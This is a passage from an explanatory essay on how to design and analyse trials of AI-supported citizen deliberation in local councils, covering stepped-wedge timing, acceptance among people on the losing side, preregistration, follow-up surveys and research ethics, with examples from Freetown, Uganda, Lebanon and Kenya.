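| Third group | 40% | 38% | 36% | **37%** |

The bold figures average 38.3% and the others 38.7%, so the tool appears to do slight harm, but only because most of the "after" surveys took place later, when trust was lower everywhere. On any single date when some towns have switched and others haven't, trust is 3 points higher in the towns that have switched. Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard (2019), in *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*, say the analysis must always adjust for time. They give the example of 128 villages in Devon, England, that received a programme of physical activities in four waves. The researchers surveyed a new random sample of households after each wave, and the trial took nearly two years.

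At 18 months all the towns have switched and none is left for comparison, so the trial can measure little about effects that take a year to appear. The design also needs a recurring decision, such as the yearly budget for street repairs, rather than a single one, such as closing Mill Street. The supplier will probably have replaced the underlying LLM before the last towns switch, so the researchers should either keep one version throughout or record every change. If they allow changes, they are testing a service rather than a particular model.

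### Following the people who lost

The process affects the council's decision, and therefore who still opposes it, so acceptance among the losers is hard to compare between processes. Suppose two towns each have 100 residents, 40 of whom initially oppose closing a street. In the first town, the council holds an ordinary consultation and closes the street completely, and 16 of the 40 accept the decision. In the second, the council holds an AI-supported discussion and decides to let lorries in until nine. This wins over 20 of the 40, and 4 of the remaining 20 accept the decision. Acceptance among those who still oppose the decision is 40% in the first town and 20% in the second, even though more of the original opponents support or accept the decision in the second town (24, compared with 16).

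Researchers should therefore classify people by what they wanted before the discussion. Of the original 40 opponents, 16 support or accept the decision in the first town and 24 in the second. Researchers should separately report the 20 people who changed sides.

In Freetown, Sierra Leone, researchers and the city council invited 1,809 property owners to discuss local projects with politicians on WhatsApp and vote on them, according to IGC's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?* Trust in local politicians and institutions rose among both supporters and opponents of the mayor's party, and the gains lasted for months. Payment of property tax did not change on average, but it rose by 7.4 percentage points among the mayor's supporters and fell by 4 points among opponents, even though the opponents' trust had risen. This may be because the discussions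 taught people where their own party stood on a disputed tax reform.

The Freetown comparison group received the same public services, which separates the effect of participating from the benefit of a new project. However, only participants got a message when their project was complete, so the rise in trust may come partly from hearing that the city had delivered. The illustrative trial includes reply and no-reply towns to separate the effect of participating from the effect of hearing back.

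### Fixing the analysis in advance, and waiting

With three comparisons, three survey dates and five outcomes, the trial allows 45 tests, about two of which would be significant by chance alone. Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. The plan could name one main outcome, which is trust in the council on the OECD's 0–10 scale, measured six months after the decision among everyone invited. The main comparison could be AI-supported against human-run deliberation, with everything else secondary. The plan also needs to cover the measures of who spoke and whose points survived.

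A plan protects readers most when the results are mixed. In Uganda, researchers tested public forums where citizens could question officials. *The impact of community-based monitoring on public service delivery* reports that the prespecified analysis found no significant effect on public services in general, although agricultural services improved. Without a plan, the agricultural result could easily have been presented as the main finding. For the Lebanese trial, WZB's *Vertical Social Cohesion in Lebanon* (2025) had published the core hypothesis that participation would raise trust in local government. Readers can therefore see that the survey answers did not support it, even though people gave more money.

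The teams should survey people again six and twelve months after the decision. By six months residents know how the council responded, and by twelve they can see whether the bollards are up and the loading bay works. In Freetown, the effects on people's views of the council's corruption and efficiency were strongest in the final survey, after participants had seen the promised projects.

Two follow-up surveys of the same people give less information than surveys of two independent samples, because people tend to repeat their answers. If the answers correlate at 0.7, averaging both surveys cuts the required number of people by 15%, not by half. Burlig (2019) shows that trials end up the wrong size when such correlation over time is left out of the calculations. Twelve months is also too short to learn whether a council that consults every year gradually earns more trust.

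### Real towns cannot have staged results

Fulay and colleagues could study people on the losing side efficiently because they told everyone that the vote had gone against them. A council can't do this, because a shopkeeper who believes that the street will close may give up her lease before she learns the truth, and residents who discover the deception would have good reason to distrust the next vote. Invented decisions belong in online experiments where they have no real consequences, with a full explanation at the end. Even there, the experiments measure how people react to losing something they may never have expected to affect them.

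A public draw can make losing random without deceiving anyone. Before the discussion, the council announces that it will draw lots between two acceptable street plans if they finish within two percentage points of each other. After a draw, the researchers can compare winners with losers directly. The method only covers close results, and losing a draw may hurt less than losing to a majority.

Residents also can't opt out of their town's process, although they can refuse the surveys. In Kenya, a national research commission and a university ethics board approved the trial, participants in surveys and meetings gave informed consent, and local leaders heard about the study in advance. In the illustrative trial, councils that hadn't published a reply would do so after the last survey. In the AI towns, an official would read every comment before the council voted, so that no one would lose a loading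 bay because an LLM left out their comment. The trial would then be testing the LLM together with this check, so a council that later dropped the check to save money couldn't rely on the results.

A larger sample won't fix the selection of councils. Those that agree to have their process chosen at random, and to explain themselves in public if the draw requires it, are probably more willing than most to listen to residents.
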